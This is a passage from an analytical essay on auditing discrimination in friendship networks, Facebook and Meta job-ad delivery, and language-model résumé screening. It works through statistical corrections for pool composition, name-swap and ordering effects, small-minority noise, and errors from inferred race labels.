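Suppose 20 minority members have 8 ties each and 80 majority members have 3 each. The minority is 20% of the people but has 160 of the 400 tie ends, or 40%. Joining the ends at random gives about 32 ties within the minority, 72 within the majority and 96 between them. The minority's Coleman index is then (0.4 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.25, which looks like a preference for their own group. The majority's is −1, as if its members avoided each other. The corrected measure gives √(64 × 144) / 96 = 1, so *h* is 0.5, which indicates no preference in either group.

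They applied the method to gender in four sets of data. In American and Spanish schools, where boys and girls are about equally common, the correction made little difference, and the results tracked assortativity, a standard measure. The correction mattered more for co-authorship in computer science and physics, where women are a minority whose share has changed over time. In both fields, the corrected measure showed more own-gender preference than assortativity did, and it showed a decline in that preference over the years that assortativity did not show.

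The null model corrects for how many ties each group has, but it still treats the whole network as the pool, so any physicist can be paired with any other, whatever their specialism or country. If women are more common in some specialisms than in others, the corrected *h* will include sorting by specialism. A tendency to befriend friends of friends also distorts the estimate, though Sajjadi and colleagues found the error was small in networks where people favoured their own group.

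Holding activity fixed may also hide some of the exclusion an auditor wants to find. If the majority turns minority members away, the minority will have fewer ties. The null model holds that low number fixed and predicts fewer ties between the groups, so the estimate misses part of the exclusion.

### Two ads for one audience

Advertising platforms decide which users see a job advert, and so who might apply. A choice effect on the platform can therefore become an opportunity effect for the employer's screening model. An auditor can't see who was online or what other advertisers were bidding. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) therefore ran different ads on Facebook at the same time, for the same audience and with the same budget, so that the pool, though unknown, was the same for every ad.

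The researchers advertised eleven kinds of job, each with five different pictures, and targeted every ad at the same list of North Carolina voters. The audience for the lumber job ads was 90% male and 72% White. The audience for the supermarket cashier ads was 85% female, and the audience for the taxi driver ads was 75% Black. Other advertisers may well have bid more for some users than for others, but that competition affected all the ads equally, so it can't explain the differences between them.

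The reason this works is easiest to see in odds. Let *w* be the weight that the platform gives a woman relative to a man when it delivers an ad. The odds that a recipient is a woman are *w* times the odds that an available user is a woman. Dividing one ad's odds by another's removes the unknown pool:

[q₁ / (1 − q₁)] / [q₂ / (1 − q₂)] = w₁ / w₂

For the cashier and lumber ads, this is (0.85 / 0.15) / (0.10 / 0.90), or 51. If the weights describe delivery reasonably well, the platform's relative weight for women was about 51 times as high for the cashier ads as for the lumber ads. This calculation goes beyond the audit's own analysis. It gives only the ratio of the two weights, so it can't show which ad, if either, treated men and women neutrally.

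Equal budgets were essential. When Ali and colleagues ran the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50, men's share of the audience fell from over 55% at the lowest budgets to under 45% at the highest, probably because women cost more to reach and low-budget ads lost the auctions for them. An auditor who compared a low-budget ad with a high-budget one could mistake this effect for a response to the content.

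Another experiment tested whether the differences came from how users reacted to the ads. It used pictures that were 98% transparent, so users saw only a white square but software could still read the image. In a test aimed at all adult US users, the audience was about 60% male for invisible pictures with stereotypically masculine subjects and about 45% male for those with stereotypically feminine subjects. Users could not have been responding to the pictures, so Facebook's software must have classified the pictures and chosen the audience accordingly.

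### The qualified audience

Facebook could have replied that more men than women on the list were qualified for lumber work. American law allows employers to consider genuine job requirements, so the relevant pool is the users who were in the target audience, online and qualified. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tried to hold all three constant by pairing ads for jobs that had similar requirements but were at employers with different proportions of women. Anyone qualified to deliver pizzas for Domino's should also be qualified to deliver groceries for Instacart, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men and more than half of Instacart's were women.

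They ran each pair on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021, with three audiences. The table shows how many of the three trials found a statistically significant gender difference between the paired ads. For the "conversion" goal, the advertiser asks for people likely to apply, and for "reach" it asks for as many people as possible.

| Job | Employers and share of women | Facebook, conversion | Facebook, reach | LinkedIn, conversion |
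|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2%), Instacart (over 50%) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff), Netflix (35% of technical staff) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Sales associate | A car dealer (17.9% in the industry), a jeweller (62% in the industry) | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The gender differences in who saw Facebook's ads matched those in the existing workforces, with more women seeing the Instacart, Netflix and jewellery ads. The differences shrank but did not disappear when the advertiser aimed for reach, so a request for likely applicants can't fully explain them.

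The LinkedIn result is weaker evidence of equal treatment than the zeros make it seem. LinkedIn doesn't report recipients' gender, so Imana and colleagues inferred it from each recipient's county, which the platform withheld for 31% to 44% of the impressions in the trials they tabulate. That left one sales trial with 305 impressions for one ad and 358 for the other, too few for a gap of less than about 8 percentage points to be significant. They are also inconsistent about the one significant trial. They describe the result as the opposite of what they expected, but report that more women saw the jeweller's ad, as they had hypothesised.

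Similar qualifications don't guarantee similar interest. Women may have been more likely than men to click on the Instacart ad, and Facebook may have predicted this correctly. The paired ads show that the platform's delivery varied with something other than qualifications. They don't isolate a learned preference in the strict sense, because nobody changed a user's gender while keeping their browsing history the same.

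### Audits after Meta's settlement

Both audits describe Facebook as it was before a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, in which its parent company, Meta, agreed to change how it delivers housing ads. Meta later voluntarily extended the new system to job and credit ads. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), Meta calculates each group's share of all the ads that users in the target audience saw over the past 30 days. It then compares this with the group's share of the views of the ad in question and adjusts the bids to bring the two shares closer.

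Meta's baseline therefore measures the pool directly. It also accounts for activity, much as the null model does, because someone who sees twice as many ads counts twice. It does not account for qualifications.

The measure of success is less satisfactory. For two groups, the settlement's *variance* is the size of the gap q − p, and one of its thresholds is 10 percentage points. An ad could therefore pass even if a racial group that made up 8% of the available audience received none of its views. The settlement also counts views rather than people. In the 2025 audit's example, an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly balanced.

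To test the system, Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical ads. They declared one ad in each pair as a housing ad, though none was, so that Meta would apply the correction. In the race tests, all 18 uncorrected ads missed the 10-point threshold and all 18 corrected ads met it. The auditors couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the corrected ads, which assumes that the system works. But the change in delivery was large enough to see without a baseline. The audience for a hair-product ad was 60% to 65% Black without the correction and 43% to 44% Black with it.

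When they declared the same ad as a job ad, the audience was still 55% to 60% Black. The voluntary version for job ads therefore seems to do much less than the housing version, although this result comes from one hair-product ad shown to three audiences. Across the 36 pairs, the corrected ads reached about 10% fewer people on average and cost about 12% more per person reached.

A Dutch case also concerned job ads. In Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an interview from October 2026, Berty Bannor said that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had found gender discrimination in how Meta showed them. Bannor is a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, a women's rights organisation that took legal action over the algorithm. The interview also describes a test some years earlier in which the campaign group Global Witness ran real vacancies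 on Facebook with gender-neutral pictures and wording and found that the platform showed them selectively by gender.

The pool can be hard to measure outside a controlled experiment, as it is with Google's search ads. In *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency that was advertising help for small businesses. In one campaign set to maximize clicks, men accounted for 55.0% of views by users of known gender. The agency wanted 50%, to match the state's population. But the ads appeared only to people who searched for business terms, and if most of those people were men, the pool could explain the excess.

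A second campaign is a better comparison. It had the same keywords and budget but was set to find people who would go on to use the website, and 48.6% of its views came from men. Since both campaigns ran for 31 weeks in 2024, the difference between them probably reflects the bidding goal rather than who was searching.

Google also labels some users' gender as unknown. If a quarter of the first campaign's views had come from these users, men's true share could have been anywhere from 41% to 66%. Corpus and Koenecke left them out of the main figures and, as a check, simulated several plausible gender mixes for them. The campaigns they redesigned to balance delivery could still reach users of unknown gender, partly because earlier research suggests that these users are more likely to be poor or non-binary.

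### A record or a controlled audience

These designs avoid the small-minority test's main assumptions, that many settings differ only in *p* and that a straight line continues to zero. They can estimate a preference in one evenly mixed school or audience. But they require access or money. The friendship study used Meta's internal data, and several of its authors worked there. Outsiders could run both ad audits as ordinary advertisers, but the 2019 audit cost more than $8,500 and the 2021 audit nearly $5,000.

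An employer could use a shared pool in the same way, without buying ads. Suppose a filter removes an unknown share of women's applications before a screening model compares the rest. The employer runs its old model and a possible replacement on the same remaining applications, with shortlists of the same length. Across all the applications on file, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.3 with the old model and 0.6 with the new one. The filter affects both ratios equally, so the new model gives women twice the relative weight the old one did.

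To learn whether the new model is neutral, the employer also needs a record of the effective pool, the applications that got through the filter. If that record shows that the filter halved women's odds, and the men's and women's applications are otherwise comparable, the weight is 0.6 for the whole system and 1.2 for the new model. The new model then slightly favours women, though the whole system still falls short of the four-fifths rule.

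## Experiments that change the make-up of the pool

Sociologists have to work with existing minority shares. They can't, for example, raise the Black share of Vermont's population to 10% and observe how marriage patterns change. An auditor with access to a screening model can set *p* directly, by putting a woman's name on one résumé in a list of 20, then on five, then on ten. The small-minority test has to assume that settings differ only in *p*, and in this experiment they do, because only the names on the résumés change.

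### Slates of eight

Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *What You See Is What You Get?*, varied the number of women in the pools they showed to human choosers. They wrote eight fictional profiles for each of 14 professions and recruited more than 4,900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant saw one slate of eight candidates and ranked the four they would recommend to a friend. Two, four or six of the eight were women, and 100 participants saw each type of slate for each profession. The researchers assigned names and pronouns to the profiles at random, so the women and men had equally good records on average.

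Even a neutral chooser won't pick exactly two women from every balanced slate. The benchmark for chance is the *hypergeometric distribution*, which describes random draws from a fixed group when nobody goes back in after being drawn. If K of N candidates are women and the chooser picks n, the chance of picking exactly k women is

P(k) = C(K, k) × C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. A slate of eight contains 70 possible sets of four. If four of the eight are women, only one of those sets has no women, a chance of 1.4%. If two are women, 15 sets leave both out, so a neutral chooser would do that 21% of the time.

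The table shows how many participants out of 100 picked each number of women from a balanced slate, alongside two versions of the counts expected by chance.

| Balanced slates | 0 women | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Women's share of picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, hypergeometric | 1.4 | 22.9 | 51.4 | 22.9 | 1.4 | 50% |
| Chance, binomial | 6.3 | 25.0 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 6.3 | 50% |
| OB-GYN | 1 | 16 | 40 | 27 | 16 | 60% |
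| Nanny | 0 | 18 | 40 | 35 | 7 | 58% |
| Dermatologist | 5 | 28 | 49 | 18 | 0 | 45% |
| Urologist | 6 | 23 | 48 | 22 | 1 | 47% |
| Administrative assistant | 1 | 17 | 49 | 31 | 2 | 54% |

The binomial distribution gives every pick the same odds, as if the chosen candidates went back on the slate. Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *hyperFA\*IR*, a framework for testing whether rankings are fair, explain why this is inaccurate for small pools. Suppose one of ten candidates belongs to a protected group and the first five picks all go to others. That candidate now has a one-in-five chance of being next, but the binomial model still puts it at one in ten. They report that the binomial and hypergeometric distributions start to diverge once a chooser takes more than about 10% of the pool. The participants in the slate experiment took half, so the choice of benchmark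 matters a great deal. Six of them picked no women as urologists, which is about four times the number the hypergeometric distribution predicts but almost exactly the number the binomial predicts.

Using their own test, Peng and colleagues found no bias on balanced slates in ten of the 14 professions, including plumbers, of whom only 3.5% are women in reality. The exceptions were OB-GYNs and nannies, where participants favoured women, and dermatologists and urologists, where they favoured men. That test compares the whole distribution with chance, so a few unusual slates can change its result. The six participants who picked no women account for nearly all of the urologist result. On a test of the average share alone, the result for urologists would not be significant (p ≈ 0.15), but the result for administrative assistants, which was not significant on the original test, would be (p ≈ 0.03).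 The results for OB-GYNs and nannies are significant on either test.

They also conclude that bias disappears when they count only each participant's top choice, but for OB-GYNs it doesn't seem to. Women were 59% of top choices and 60% of all picks, so the preference was practically the same. The top-choice result just misses significance because it rests on a quarter as many picks.

Picking half the slate also hides part of a preference, since a chooser who keeps taking women soon runs out of them. The 60% share for OB-GYNs corresponds to odds of 1.5, but producing that share over four picks takes a group weight *w* of about 1.8. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues include a weighted version of their model that handles this. Its formula for the first pick is the same as the one given earlier for *w*. As the picks continue, the selected share drifts back towards the pool's share, and the two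 are equal once the chooser has taken everyone. An experiment that asks for one pick avoids the problem.

### Biases that depend on the slate

The unbalanced slates are more relevant to the small-minority test, which assumes that a preference stays the same as *p* changes. Peng and colleagues report five cases in which men or women, taken separately, showed a bias on an unbalanced slate. In four of them, men favoured whichever gender was scarce. They favoured women as OB-GYNs and general physicians when only a quarter of the slate were women, and men as dermatologists and urologists when only a quarter were men. In the fifth, by contrast, women choosing a urologist picked too few women from slates that had only two.

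Physicians are the clearest example, because the balanced slates showed no overall bias for that profession (51% women). An experiment that used only balanced slates would have made these choosers look unbiased.

The evidence is fairly thin, though. There are 56 comparisons (two unbalanced slates, 14 professions and two genders of participant), and about three would fall below the 5% threshold by chance. The smallest of the five p-values is 0.004, but a standard correction for 56 tests would require one below 0.001. For seven professions, including plumbers and software engineers, none of the slates showed a bias. The experiment is a reason to suspect that preferences depend on the pool, but it doesn't establish how often they do.

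### Name swaps in language models

Most audits of language models change the names without changing the make-up of the pool. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified, then swapped the names and asked again. Across 70 professions and 30,690 decisions, the models picked the woman 56.9% of the time, a group weight of 1.32. Every model picked women more often than men. With the models' decisions combined, women were also picked more often in every profession, though the result for carpenters wasn't significant.

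Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised the share of choices that went to women to 58.9%. Replacing the names with neutral labels, and balancing which label stood for which gender, brought it back to parity. These checks make it very likely that the gender signal caused the difference. But the preference appeared mostly when the models had to compare candidates. When Rozado asked the same models to score each CV separately from 1 to 10, the gap in women's favour was negligible.

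Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, showed each model one profile and one real job posting and asked for a yes or no on whether to invite the candidate to a phone screen, so the models did not compare candidates. They tested 14 models, each on 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. They also tested gender in 13 of the models. The table gives some of their results, with ratios calculated from the published callback rates and gaps.

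| Model | Release | Black minus White callbacks | Black/White ratio | Women minus men | Women/men ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | −2.12 points | 0.98 | −1.92 points | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | +0.35 | 1.01 | +5.80 | 1.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | +3.01 | 1.07 | +0.84 | 1.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | +1.04 | 1.02 | +2.12 | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | +0.14 | 1.00 | −0.11 | 1.00 |
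| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | +1.60 | 1.03 | +0.67 | 1.01 |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names, as human employers had in earlier field experiments, and also favoured male names. None of the later models significantly favoured White or male names. Most favoured Black names, women's names or both, and GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that changes in the later stages of training caused it. The later results are consistent across eight companies, but the evidence for the earlier generation is weak because it comes from only one model.

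Gaps in percentage points can also mislead. Claude 3 Haiku approved only about a quarter of the profiles, so its gap of 5.8 points put men's callback rate at about 0.79 of women's, just below the four-fifths threshold. At GPT-3.5-turbo's approval rate of 91%, the same gap would have given a ratio of 0.94. GPT-oss-120b's results need caution because it approved 13% of profiles in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the prompt was supposedly the same. Something besides the names must have differed.

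### A higher salary for the man

Another audit points in the opposite direction. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models each estimated a salary for every version separately, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role.

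The versions differed in their descriptions as well as their names. A female version might describe an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and the matching male version a "technical" professional and "technical lead". When Keita and colleagues gave both versions of 300 résumés the same wording, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models in the recruiter role, but in only one of four in the expert role. Where they could detect this effect, it made up between a third and three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptions made up the rest. An employer might reasonably treat a technical lead differently from a people manager, so only the part due to the name, title and pronouns is a learned preference in the sense of a response to the group signal alone.

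The form of the question can affect disparities as much as the choice of model. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) compares models that had to choose between two equally qualified candidates with models that could decline to choose. Both selected women more often than men. For software engineering jobs, though, models that could decline selected White applicants more often than Black ones, unlike those that had to choose. In another audit, *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025), the rate at which models recommended women for Indian job ads ranged from 1.4% for Ministral to 87.3% for Gemma. An employer therefore can't infer much about its own tool from an audit of a different model, or even of the same model with a different prompt.

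### What a swap leaves open

A name swap isolates the group signal because it holds everything else fixed, including the minority share *p*. It therefore measures the group weight at only one value of *p*, which is 50% in a pair with one man and one woman.

Suppose a model is neutral between one man and one woman but halves a woman's chances when she is the only woman among 20 applicants. In a paired audit, *w* would be 1 and the model would pass. A model that favours whichever group is larger would also pass, since neither group is larger in a pair. Adding more pairs to the audit would not reveal the bias in either model.

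A single-résumé screen, by contrast, reads one application at a time, so its score can't depend on how many women applied. The result of a swap then holds at any minority share, as long as the employer keeps the same cut-off. Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, report that most earlier systems for recommending job candidates score them one by one. They propose a method that reads a whole list, partly to save computation and partly so that the model can compare candidates. An auditor should therefore find out which kind of tool an employer uses before planning an experiment, because varying the pool is useful only if the tool reads more than one candidate at once.

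### Order, labels and decoys

Models that read lists also respond to factors unrelated to the candidates. In the CV pairs that Rozado tested, the models picked whoever came first 63.5% of the time, a larger effect than gender had. If the two effects multiply, a man listed first would beat an equally qualified woman listed second about 57% of the time, even though the models favoured women. Only swapping the order of the CVs kept this from distorting the result.

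The direction of the effect isn't stable either. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four newer models on pairs of résumés in which one candidate was better qualified. All four picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. When it came first, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time. In lists of four, the models picked the strongest résumé most often when it came last. Auditors therefore have to randomise the order, because they can't correct for it by assuming that models favour the top of the list.

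Models may also prefer certain labels, such as "A" over "B", regardless of which candidate has them. Du and Liu treat this as a separate bias and note that models can overlook documents in the middle of a long input. Both problems are more serious when the minority is small. With ten women on a list of 20, favourable and unfavourable places roughly balance out within each list. A lone woman has only one place and one label per list, so the effects balance out only over many lists.

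Other candidates on the list can affect a choice too. The formula for *w* assumes that adding a third candidate doesn't change the odds between the first two, a condition known as *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated it. In one task, the first nurse had three years of experience in clinical decisions and six in patient care, and the second had six in clinical decisions and three in patient care. Adding a third nurse, with two and five years, made the models more likely to choose the first. The third nurse was worse than the first on both counts but better than the second on patient care, which is no reason to change the choice between those two. The same effect appeared in nearly all the jobs tested, and explaining it in the prompt did not reliably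 remove it.

With GPT-3.5, such a decoy helped the candidate it resembled only when the two had the same gender. With GPT-4, matching gender made no significant difference on average. These are old models and the candidates had only two qualifications each, but the GPT-3.5 result suggests a way for the group weight to depend on the pool. The only woman on a list can't have a female decoy, while each man may have several male ones, so her chances would suffer even if the model had no general preference for men. Her chances would improve as more women joined the list. Valkanova and Yordanov similarly point out that if some candidates are decoys for others, a gender could gain picks simply by being overrepresented.

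### Lists with different shares

One study varies a group's share of the lists given to language models, though the lists contain academic references rather than job candidates. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2025) gave four models the abstracts of 660 research papers, each with a list of 20, 30 or 48 works that the paper had cited. It replaced the real author names with invented ones, all male or all female for each work, and asked the models to pick the ten most relevant works. The minority gender had between 2 and 16 works on a list. Each work took a turn with minority names, so differences in relevance cancelled out.

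When the lists were evenly split, none of the models showed a significant gender gap. On uneven lists, GPT-4o favoured male authors even when men were the minority. When women were the minority on lists of 30 or more, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku also favoured the male majority, though they had no consistent preference for men as such. When women were the majority, they generally got about their fair share. GPT-4o-mini showed little bias in most conditions.

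This is the most direct evidence so far that a language model's group weight can depend on *p*. It also conflicts with most of the human results, in which choosers tended to favour the scarcer gender. The evidence is less conclusive because the uneven conditions produced more data. For every work to appear in the minority once, a list with 2 of 20 in the minority needs ten versions, while an evenly split list needs only two. A small preference could therefore have reached significance on the uneven lists and not on the even ones. However, he reports that the even lists came out close to parity, so the difference in data is unlikely to explain a large gap.

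The other problem is that the models nearly always picked ten works, which is half of a list of 20 but only about a fifth of a list of 48. Bias grew with the length of the list, but some of that growth would occur even if the preference stayed the same. With a constant *w* of 0.5, the minority's selection rate would be about 0.6 of the majority's when 2 of 20 works are in the minority, and about 0.54 when 8 of 48 are.

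In *Once Upon a Team*, Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2026) asked three models to pick software teams of six from groups of ten real GitHub profiles. Every group had two people from each of five countries, so the countries' shares of the pool stayed constant. The researchers write in their introduction that Nigerian candidates were less likely to be selected, but their results show the opposite. The odds of selection were 1.39 to 1.54 times as high for Nigerians as for Americans, depending on the model. The profiles were real, so other differences between them may explain part of this gap despite the statistical controls.

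Parziale and colleagues did not fix how many people in each group used she/her pronouns, so that share would have varied by chance. Their data are public, so someone could check whether the odds for these candidates depended on how many of them were in the group. GPT-4o-mini gave candidates who used she/her odds 0.79 times those of candidates who used he/him. However, the researchers ran every group ten times and treated the runs as independent, so the true margin of error is probably wider than they report.

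GPT-4o-mini appears in five of these audits, and its apparent gender preference changes with the task. It picked women more often when choosing between two CVs and approved them slightly more often when screening candidates one at a time. It estimated higher salaries for men, showed little gender bias in choosing references, and was less likely to put people with she/her pronouns on a team. The share of women differed among these tests, but so did nearly everything else, so we can't isolate the effect of that share.

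A search found no study that reduces a group's share of a candidate list towards zero. In the citation experiment, a minority of two on a list of 20 is 10%. Across their plumber slates, Peng and colleagues roughly matched the real share of women, 3%, but each slate had only eight candidates. They put one woman on each of 24 slates and none on the rest, so every participant saw a slate with either 12.5% women or none.

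### Twenty résumés, one pick

A simple experiment combining parts of the studies above would fill this gap, but nobody seems to have run it on a hiring model.

An auditor takes 20 résumés of similar quality for one job and puts minority names on 1, 2, 5 or 10 of them. The names come from long lists, because a single name can have an effect of its own. Roy and colleagues found no significant difference between two groups of Indian surnames on average, yet in one case GPT-OSS-120B scored the same résumé 55 under one surname and 78 under another. The auditor randomises which résumés get the minority names, the order of the list and the labels, then asks the model for one candidate. After many runs at each minority share, *w* is the selection-rate ratio. If the minority has one place in 20 and gets 14 picks in 530 runs, *q* is 2.6% and *w* is about 0.5. Because the model picks only one candidate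 per run, it can't run out of minority candidates, the problem that distorted the odds in Flache and Stark's simulated schools.

The number of runs needed depends heavily on the share. The next table gives the approximate number for an 80% chance of detecting a preference at the usual 5% level, if the runs are independent. The last column uses the weight that the 22 models showed in pairs of CVs.

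| Minority names in 20 | q if neutral | q if w = 0.5 | Runs to detect w = 0.5 | Runs to detect w = 1.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 33.3% | 70 | 410 |
| 5 | 25% | 14.3% | 115 | 500 |
| 2 | 10% | 5.3% | 270 | 970 |
| 1 | 5% | 2.6% | 530 | 1,800 |

These experiments are probably affordable. The 3,000 team selections by Parziale and colleagues cost about $30, although full résumés are longer than GitHub profiles. Bringing the minority share much closer to zero is harder. With one minority name in 100, detecting a *w* of 0.5 would take about 2,600 runs, each five times as long, so the model would have to process about 25 times as much text. Long lists also make the problems with order worse.

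Using the citation study's rotation here could reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose each of the 20 résumés takes one turn with the only minority name while the order stays fixed. A neutral and perfectly consistent model would pick the same résumé every time, so it would pick the minority name exactly once in 20 runs. Differences in quality would no longer add noise, and a shortfall in minority picks would show up in fewer runs. How many runs this saves depends on how consistent the model is.

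The auditor should also run each uneven list both ways, with women as the minority and then with men, to separate a preference for men from a preference for the majority. Suppose women have a weight of 0.6 when they are 2 in 20, and men have a weight of 0.9 when they are 2 in 20. Assuming the two penalties multiply, the penalty for being in the minority is the square root of 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.73, and the penalty for being a woman is the square root of 0.6 / 0.9, or 0.82.

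### If the weight changes with the share

A constant *w* would be the most convenient result, because a paired audit would then hold for any pool. A change in the selection-rate ratio between vacancies would then have to come from something else, such as a filter, the résumés or how selective the employer was.

If *w* falls as the minority becomes rarer, paired audits understate the problem. The most affected candidates would be those who apply where few others from their group do, such as women in engineering. A falling *w* could also hide an opportunity effect in the records. For example, a reserved place on every slate raises the ratio when the minority is rare, but the falling *w* would lower it again.

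A rising *w* would mean the model favours a candidate who stands out, as some of the human choosers seemed to do. In the employer's records, this would look the same as a reserved place, because both make the ratio rise with 1/*p*. In the experiment, the auditor can tell them apart because the auditor decides who is on the list.

Detecting a change in *w* between two shares takes more runs than detecting a preference at one share. If the group makes up 1 in 20 of the pool and the true weight is 0.5, 530 runs give a 95% interval of about 0.29 to 0.86. If a model is neutral when the group's share is 10 in 20 but has a weight of 0.5 when it is 1 in 20, an auditor would need about 150 runs at 10 in 20 and 1,150 at 1 in 20 to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

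The measured weight can then help explain the employer's own figures. Suppose women are 5% of the applicants on file and their selection-rate ratio is 0.4. If the experiment gives a *w* of 0.8 at that share, the other factors come to 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5, which suggests that a filter or differences in the résumés are the larger cause. The auditor should use résumés from the employer's real pool for this comparison. Names probably matter most when candidates are otherwise hard to separate, so a weight from 20 closely matched résumés could overstate the model's contribution to the disparity.

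## Errors that grow as the minority shrinks

In an experiment, the auditor knows whose name is on each résumé and can run the model repeatedly, but hiring records offer neither advantage. The small-minority test also depends most on the settings with the smallest minorities, where the records include few minority applicants and, if the auditor has to guess who belongs to which group, the labels are least reliable.

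The two problems distort the test in opposite directions. Chance makes disparities seem to persist in tiny minorities, which under the test's rule is evidence of biased opportunities. Wrong labels make disparities seem to fade, which is evidence of choice under the same rule. The hiring examples that follow are hypothetical, and their figures come from probability calculations.

### None of the ten selected

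Suppose 500 people apply for a job, 10 of them from the minority, and a neutral model selects 50. The chance that it selects none of the 10 is about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The selection-rate ratio is then zero, the same as if the model rejected all 10 because they belong to the minority. If the model selects one of the 10, the ratio is 1, and if it selects two, the ratio is 2.04, with no possible values in between.

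The table shows how often this neutral model would put each group below the four-fifths threshold.

| Minority applicants out of 500 | Minority below four-fifths | Majority below four-fifths |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 23% | 23% |
| 100 | 30% | 28% |
| 50 | 42% | 22% |
| 25 | 53% | 23% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |

With five minority applicants, no outcome satisfies the rule for both groups, because selecting none gives a ratio of 0 and selecting one gives a ratio of about 2.

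The false-alarm rate drops between 25 and 10 applicants because a model can only select a whole number of people. A neutral model would select 2.5 of the 25 on average, and selecting 2 already counts as a failure. Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, call this unevenness "jaggedness". They examined 21 measures of classifier performance and found that adding one person to a small group can considerably shift the distribution of its scores. They also counted the cases in which each measure is undefined, usually because it requires dividing by zero.

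Undefined cases can distort the results more than noise does. Analysts often take the logarithm of a ratio before averaging, but the ratio is zero when the model selects no minority applicants, and zero has no logarithm. If an auditor drops those vacancies, the average ratio in the rest, even for a neutral model, is 1.09 with 25 minority applicants, 1.56 with 10 and 2.48 with 5. Plotted against 1/*p*, these averages rise as they would if the employer had reserved a place for the minority, although the employer reserved none.

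### Why summaries overstate the gaps

If the auditor keeps the zeros, chance errors nearly cancel over many vacancies, and the average ratio stays close to 1. They don't cancel in a summary that counts every gap as positive, whichever group it favours. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six such summaries, including the difference between the highest and lowest group rates and the average distance from the mean. In their simulations, all six overstated the true differences between groups. The overstatement is worst when some groups are small.

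For the variance, they could work out the size of the error:

expected variance of observed rates = variance of true rates + average of σ²

Here σ is the standard error of a group's rate, the typical size of its chance error. The correction estimates σ² for each group and subtracts the average, replacing any negative result with zero. Lum and colleagues trace this estimator to 1954 work by the statistician William Cochran.

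In the example with 10 minority applicants and a 10% selection rate for everyone, σ² is 0.1 × 0.9 / 10 = 0.009 for the minority and about 0.0002 for the majority. The typical gap between the two observed rates is the square root of the sum of these variances, or 9.6 percentage points, which is nearly as large as the selection rate. With 100 minority applicants, it would be 3.4 points. An auditor who plotted the average size of the gap against *p* would see it grow as the minority shrank, even though there was no bias.

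The correction works on average but can fail in a single vacancy. The usual estimate of σ² uses the observed rate, so if the model selected nobody from the minority, the estimate is zero and the minority's noise goes uncorrected. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), which proposes a training method that allows for uncertainty, describes the same fall to zero and warns that a few tiny groups could dominate a model's training. An auditor should therefore average the correction over many vacancies with similar minority shares.

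Estimating a margin of error for the corrected variance is also difficult. A common method, the bootstrap, repeatedly draws random samples from the data and recalculates the result, which adds further chance error. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true performance, and none of the 1,000 supposedly 95% intervals for the corrected variance contained the true value. When they also subtracted the error from resampling, between 93% and 99.7% of intervals contained it, depending on the scenario. On a standard census income dataset, the uncorrected intervals indicated that a model's true positive rate varied by race and by age, while the corrected ones included zero.

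### Wrong labels at low shares

Many organisations don't record race, so auditors infer it. The standard American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines how common a person's surname is in each racial group with the racial make-up of their neighbourhood. It gives a probability for each group, and auditors often assign each person to the most likely group.

Let *s* be the share of minority members whom the labels recognise and *e* the share of everyone else whom they wrongly place in the minority. Among people labelled as minority, the odds of being a real member are

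(s / e) × p / (1 − p)

With *s* = 90% and *e* = 2%, a minority label multiplies the odds that someone belongs to the minority by 45. At a minority share of 20%, about 92% of the labelled group are real members. At 1%, the odds start at 1 to 99 and only 31% of the labelled group are real members, so most of the group belongs to the majority.

Suppose the true selection-rate ratio is R, and labelling errors have nothing to do with who is selected. Let *m* be the share of real members in the labelled minority and *u* the share of minority members in the labelled majority. The auditor will measure

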